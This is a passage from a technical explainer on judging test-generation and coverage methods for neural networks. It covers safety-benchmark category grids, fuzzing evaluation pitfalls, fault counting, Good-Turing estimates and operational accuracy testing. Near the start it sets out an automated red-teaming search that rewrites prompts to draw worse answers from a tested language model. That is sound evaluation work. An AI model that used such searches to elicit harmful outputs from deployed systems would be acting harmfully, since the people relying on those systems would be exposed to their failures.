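Testers can also list the behaviours they care about and check that the suite has a test for each one. This needs no access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can do it for commercial models too. Safety benchmarks commonly sort risks into categories. SorryBench has 44 categories of harmful request, and the second benchmark in the RACC study has 10. The simplest measure of adequacy is the share of categories with at least one test.

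A grid adds a second dimension, such as the style of the prompt. One row might contain questions about medicines and another questions about taxes, with columns for formal requests, casual chat and text full of spelling mistakes. A search can fill the grid automatically:

1. Place a few starting prompts in the cells they belong to.
2. Pick a prompt and have a language model rewrite it for another cell.
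3. Run the tested model on the new prompt and have a judge score how bad the answer is.
4. Keep the new prompt if its cell is empty or if its answer is worse than the one already there.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until its budget runs out. Each cell keeps only its worst case, so the search can't fill the suite with many versions of one failure, which generators that reward only the number of failures tend to do. A cell without a failure may mean that the model handles such prompts well or that the search did a poor job there.

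One prompt per cell is also very little evidence. If a model fails on 1% of the prompts in a cell, a tester needs about 300 random prompts from that cell for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A grid of 20 topics and 10 styles would then need 60,000 prompts, although 200 are enough for full coverage. Covering ten languages would turn the 200 cells into 2,000, and testing each one in both short and long conversations would make 4,000. Testers can reduce the number by covering only pairs of properties, as input coverage does for latent features, but they can then miss failures that occur only when three properties combine.

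The categories may be too broad. Bohacek and colleagues cite an analysis of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, in which a model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. They consider even topic labels too coarse to show where a model is weak. Within a category such as medical advice, a model might answer questions about adults well but get children's doses wrong. The category would still count as covered if the test suite contained only questions about adults.

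Wei and colleagues used risk categories to check their own criteria. They built suites of 100 prompts from 2, 5 or 10 categories and found that coverage rose with the number of categories. Suite size can't explain the rise, since it was constant. However, they had also balanced the 100 requests that define RACC's directions across the same categories. The result shows that the criteria can detect categories they were built from, which is easier than detecting that the taxonomy lacks a whole category.

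For a particular application, the instructions given to the model can supply the list. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) treats each requirement in a prompt as an item to cover and uses a language model to decide which tests address it. The method measures how uncertain the model is about test $T$ given all the requirements $\mathcal{R}$, then measures again with extra emphasis on requirement $R_i$. The test covers $R_i$ if

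$$H(T\mid\ldots R_i^{+}\ldots)-H(T\mid\mathcal{R})<\tau$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty, $R_i^{+}$ is the emphasised requirement and $\tau$ is a threshold of zero or less. Suppose a prompt asks for a program that rejects passwords shorter than eight characters, and a test tries one with seven. If emphasising that requirement lowers the uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.6 and $\tau$ is −0.1, the test covers it. A drop to 1.98 would not be enough.

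A developer can understand the percentage of requirements covered, and an uncovered requirement shows which test to write next. But the language model may misjudge which requirement a test addresses, and the list contains only what somebody thought to write down. If the prompt never mentions passwords with accented letters, a suite can cover every requirement without testing such a password.

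## What would count as a substantial improvement

Researchers have no accepted threshold for how much better a new testing method must be to count as a substantial improvement. Guo and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate coverage criteria and no standard benchmarks for comparing them. Of the test generator studies they reviewed, 36 counted failing inputs, 9 measured how varied the failures were, and 8 examined what coverage guidance itself contributed. Researchers can therefore choose the measure that suits their tool.

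Researchers who fuzz ordinary programs had the same problem earlier, and most of their solutions carry over to neural networks. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers on better fuzzers and found flaws in every evaluation. It then compared AFL, a popular fuzzer, with a variant called AFLFast, using over 50,000 hours of processor time, and showed that such flaws can reverse a result. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found many of the same flaws.

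### The methods to beat

A new generator should beat random changes, a strong current attack and the best earlier generator.

The random baseline should be the new tool with its coverage signal switched off and everything else unchanged, including the number of altered images it returns to the queue. Otherwise evaluators may credit coverage with gains that come from the rest of the search. Klees and colleagues ran AFL this way in some of their experiments, using its option to turn off coverage tracking.

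Comparing a test generator with an adversarial attack prevents researchers from presenting a slow way of finding easy failures as progress. The attack has to make the same kind of change as the generator. If a generator may rotate images by up to 30 degrees, an attack that tries many angles and keeps the one with the highest loss is a fairer comparison than PGD on pixels. PGD already fools most undefended networks nearly every time, so a new generator can hardly improve on the number of failures and has to find faults that the attack misses.

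Including the best earlier generator in the comparison prevents an easy win over an outdated one. In Schloegel and colleagues' review, 20% of the papers left out at least one relevant competing tool, and 3% left out the tool they had built on. Beating DeepXplore would show little today, because choosing neurons at random was enough to beat it in Lee and colleagues' 2020 experiments.

### Equal conditions

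The generators also need the same starting conditions and limits:

| What should be equal | Error this prevents |
|---|---|
| Seed inputs | Crediting a method for easier or more suitable seeds |
| Computing time, including preparation | Mistaking extra effort for a better search |
| Suite size | Mistaking more tests for better tests |
| Perturbation rules | Rewarding larger changes to the inputs |

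The choice of seeds can decide the result. On nm, a program that lists the symbols in compiled files, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file. When both fuzzers started from a small non-empty file, AFLFast found 24 and AFL found 23. Readers of many papers still can't check for this effect, since half of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed did not disclose which seeds they used.

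The result can also depend on the length of the run. In another comparison on nm, AFL was significantly ahead after 6 hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24. Researchers should therefore plot results over time, so that nobody can pick a stopping time that favours their tool. Preparation time is easy to overlook. In four of the fuzzing papers, the new tool had time to analyse the program or process the seeds before timing began. A neural network generator that first trains a VAE on the data has the same advantage unless the comparison includes its training time.

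Schloegel and colleagues reran MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for programs that run out of memory, and found that its developers had lowered one program's limit on stack memory without mentioning it in their paper. The tool found the claimed crashes only under the lower limit. A comparison of two image generators would be similarly unfair if one were allowed to change each pixel by 0.5 and the other by 0.3.

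### Counting faults instead of failures

Fuzzers usually report "unique" crashes after removing apparent duplicates, but the count can still far exceed the number of bugs. AFL's method left 57,142 unique crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a program that makes the names in compiled code readable. Klees and colleagues applied the developers' later fixes one at a time, recorded which crashes each one stopped, and found that nine fixes stopped them all. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL, but it was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. MemLock also found significantly more unique crashes than AFL on three programs, but its crashes came from three bugs, while AFL found four.

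The same can happen with neural networks. The following figures are invented. Two generators test the same classifier under equal conditions. People check whether each failing image is valid and keeps its label, and an algorithm groups the valid failures into clusters, each of which stands for one fault:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded failures | 900 | 500 |
| Valid failures | 540 | 475 |
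| Clusters | 20 | 45 |

A leads by 1.8 to 1 on recorded failures, but checking validity removes 360 of A's failures and only 25 of B's, which cuts A's lead to about 1.1 to 1. B leads by 2.25 to 1 on distinct faults, and people have to check only about 11 images for each fault it finds, compared with 45 for A.

A may still be worth running. If B misses 15 of A's 20 clusters, the two generators together find 60 faults. Researchers should therefore report how much the results overlap as well as the totals.

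Clusters only estimate the number of faults, and developers have no list of corrections to a neural network against which to check that estimate. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage criteria on many types of fault, preferably real ones, or artificial ones until a comprehensive collection of real faults exists. Researchers know the true number of faults when they plant them, as in mutation testing.

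Retraining experiments give some further evidence that failures and faults differ. Byun and colleagues found that ranking inputs by uncertainty greatly increased the share of failures in a suite but did not consistently make the suite better for retraining. They suspect that many of the extra failures came from the same faults.

### Repeated runs and effect sizes

Test generators make random choices, so comparing two of them on a single run each can favor the worse one. In one run on nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs, while a run of AFLFast found about 800. But over 30 runs each, the medians were 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast.

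Statistical tests guard against this, but 63% of the papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed used none. Too few runs can also make a test useless. The usual choice, the Mann-Whitney test, uses only the ranks of the results. The results from three runs of each of two tools can be ordered in 20 ways, and only two of those orders separate the tools completely. The smallest possible *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, however large the difference is.

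An effect size shows how consistent the advantage is, and 88% of the papers reported none. The Vargha-Delaney measure is the chance that a random run of the new tool beats a random run of the old one, with ties counted as half. Suppose five runs of each find these numbers of faults:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New generator | 45 | 41 | 48 | 39 | 44 |
| Old generator | 40 | 36 | 42 | 38 | 37 |

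The new generator wins 22 of the 25 pairings, so the effect size is 0.88. The *p*-value is 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With ten runs of each generator and the same effect size, the *p*-value would be well below 0.01.

For neural networks, the runs should also include several separately trained copies of the network. Repeating the search on one copy shows only that a generator is reliably better at finding that copy's quirks.

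A consistent advantage can still be tiny. If the new generator found 41 faults in every run and the old one 40, the effect size would be 1, the highest possible. A more practical measure is how much longer the old generator would need to run to find as many faults. The improvement is trivial if another five minutes is enough, but if the old generator still hasn't found the missing fault after a week, the new one can probably find faults that the old one can't.

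### Models and faults not used for tuning

Developers adjust a tool's settings until it does well on their test cases, and those settings may work nowhere else. Schloegel and colleagues repeat earlier advice to split benchmarks into one part for tuning and one for the final comparison. A generator tuned on mislabelled training data, for example, should also be tested on faults such as missing classes or training that stopped too early. The final comparison should also include networks and image collections not used for tuning.

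The choice of test cases can matter a lot. AFLFast generally beat AFL on programs that handle compiled code, including nm and cxxfilt, but had no significant advantage on two that process images and video. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* likewise reports that test input generators that do well on simple image collections may do poorly on more complex ones.

The ranking of two methods can reverse from one task to another. In Byun and colleagues' experiments, manifold coverage was worse than random selection at finding failures in digit classifiers but much better at finding them in steering networks, so a study of digits alone would have been misleading.

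### Estimating what remains unfound

A better generator still leaves some faults unfound. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a way of estimating how many from ecology. A biologist who has caught 500 insects in a forest may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. The Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $f_1$ is the number of species caught exactly once and $n$ the number of insects. If the insects came in random order, the last one was a new species at the time only if no other insect in the collection belongs to that species. The chance of this is $f_1/n$.

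For a test generator, failures take the place of insects and types of failure the place of species. Suppose that 4 of generator A's 20 clusters and 15 of generator B's 45 contain a single failure:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Types seen once | 4 | 15 |
| Valid failures | 540 | 475 |
| Chance that the next valid failure is a new type | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| Valid failures needed to find a new type, on average | 135 | 32 |

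B has found more types and is still finding new ones faster. A is closer to exhausting what it can find, but the network may still have many faults, because the estimate covers only what the generator can reach.

A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of types within reach:

$$\hat S=S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of types found so far and $f_2$ is the number seen exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 2 for A and 9 for B, the estimated totals are about 24 types for A and 57 for B. A has found 83% of its estimated total and B 78%. But B has already found 45 types, so if the estimates are right, at least 21 of those are types A cannot find.

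These estimates can help testers decide when to stop, even if coverage has no known maximum. Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads images, and treated each path through the code as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had covered an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach, which was a good reason to continue. After 24 hours, it had covered an estimated 98%, and six more days added only about two percentage points. The time since the last new path was a much worse guide, because it often changed by a factor of thousands within a minute.

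The formulas assume that inputs are drawn independently, but a guided search builds new inputs from earlier ones. Böhme's estimates were still mostly accurate. In one case, however, statement coverage was forecast to rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in five minutes but rose to 83.3%, because AFL had found a way into new code.

Near-duplicates are a bigger problem with neural networks. If generator B saved a slightly altered copy of every failure, each type would occur at least twice, and the Good-Turing estimate would fall from 3.2% to zero even though the search had found nothing new. Keeping only one failure per seed image would reduce this problem.

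Clustering can have the same effect, because the isolated failures that HDBSCAN discards as noise are the types seen once. A tester who wants a Good-Turing estimate should therefore inspect these failures instead of dropping them. Klees and colleagues found five cases in which a standard method for removing duplicates would have discarded the only crash that revealed a bug.

The method also works when a search has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good-Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the generator's next input exposes an error, because the first error would itself be a new type. After AFL had run on libjpeg-turbo for 24 hours without finding a crash, the estimate was about one in 1.3 million.

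### Failure rates in real use

A generator does not produce inputs in the same proportions as users do, so none of these estimates gives the failure rate in real use. Measuring that rate requires a random sample of real inputs with correct labels.

If a network fails on a share $p$ of real inputs, the chance that $n$ random inputs produce no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 random inputs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise that limit to about 0.47%. Showing with the same confidence that a network fails less than once in a million inputs would take about three million labelled random inputs without a failure.

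The bound does not hold for inputs chosen by an adversary, who looks for failures instead of drawing images at random. A network could classify all 1,000 images correctly and still misclassify a slightly altered version of every one. The bound also no longer holds if conditions change. If developers retrain the network on the failures they find, they need a fresh sample, because the network may simply have learned the old one.

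Operational testing estimates performance in a particular setting, while debug testing searches for failures wherever they occur. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, argue that operational testing suits neural networks better. (The same group wrote the 2019 critique of structural coverage.) Developers expect a network to make some mistakes and judge it by its average performance, so a single failing input matters less than in ordinary software. It is also hard to correct a network from one failure.

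This argument is weaker when rare failures can be catastrophic. If a car's network misses a pedestrian in one image out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Debug testing is a better way to find these failures, and operational testing can then show how often the known ones occur.

Labelling takes most of the effort in operational testing. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to check a tumour-detection network on its own patients. The hospital has plenty of scans, but confirming whether a tumour is malignant may require surgery. If $n$ randomly sampled inputs are labelled, the typical error of the accuracy estimate is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, where $a$ is the true accuracy. At 90% accuracy, 100 labels give an error of 3 percentage points, and halving it takes 400 labels.

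A tester can estimate accuracy more precisely by dividing the inputs into groups that differ in accuracy and sampling from each. Suppose 80% of the scans are easy and the network is 99% accurate on them, while 20% are hard and it is 60% accurate on those. A random sample of 100 might contain 28 hard scans by chance and make the network look worse than it is. Taking exactly 80 easy scans and 20 hard ones prevents this. Sampling in these proportions needs about 30% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision.

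Li and colleagues first grouped inputs by the network's confidence. On three digit classifiers trained on clean data, this needed only 20–38% as many labels as random sampling. Three others, trained with two digits' labels swapped, were confidently wrong, so the method needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling in the case where a tester most needs it.

Their better method divides the activation range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, as KMNC does for every neuron. It then selects a small sample whose activations fall into these sections in nearly the same proportions as those of all the unlabelled data. Across 20 experiments, which included mislabelled training data, partly blocked cameras and low-resolution photographs, it needed 38–71% as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

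A suite chosen for coverage spreads its inputs as evenly as possible over the sections, so rare activity gets as much weight as common activity, whereas Li and colleagues match the proportions found in real use. Their study also meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. It uses a random baseline of equal size, repeats most settings 50 times, covers different types of network and measures improvement in labels saved. It offers better evidence than most coverage studies that activations are useful in testing, though for estimating accuracy and not for finding faults.

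### Whether coverage has to track adversarial failures

Kim and colleagues object to judging coverage by adversarial failures, because a suite can reveal many failures and still cover little. They think a good suite contains ordinary, borderline, unusual and adversarial inputs. Byun and colleagues compare testing on ordinary inputs to checking that software does its job, and testing on adversarial inputs to checking whether an intruder can break in. A method can be good for one kind of testing and useless for the other.

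If this objection is right, a weak correlation between coverage and adversarial failures is not strong evidence against coverage. But by the same reasoning, Ma and colleagues' finding that adversarial images raise coverage doesn't support it. The objection also doesn't explain why, in Chen and colleagues' experiments, choosing the random suite with the highest coverage hardly helped find failures on ordinary inputs.

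Even if a criterion doesn't have to track adversarial failures, it still has to predict something that matters to testers. Kim and colleagues accept this, since they say a criterion's main goal is to ensure that a suite detects all or most of the faults that might appear in real use. For a security test, those faults include attacks. For a medical classifier that no outsider can tamper with, natural errors and planted training faults would be more relevant.

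The most direct test would check whether passing a high-coverage suite is better evidence that a network is reliable than passing a random suite of the same size. Researchers could train 200 networks, plant faults in half of them, test every network on both kinds of suite, and measure each network's failure rate on a large sample of real inputs. Suppose 20% of the networks that pass the random suites turn out to be unreliable, compared with 5% of those that pass the high-coverage suites. The coverage criterion would be useful even if it did not correlate with adversarial failures, provided that the high-coverage suites did not also reject many reliable networks.
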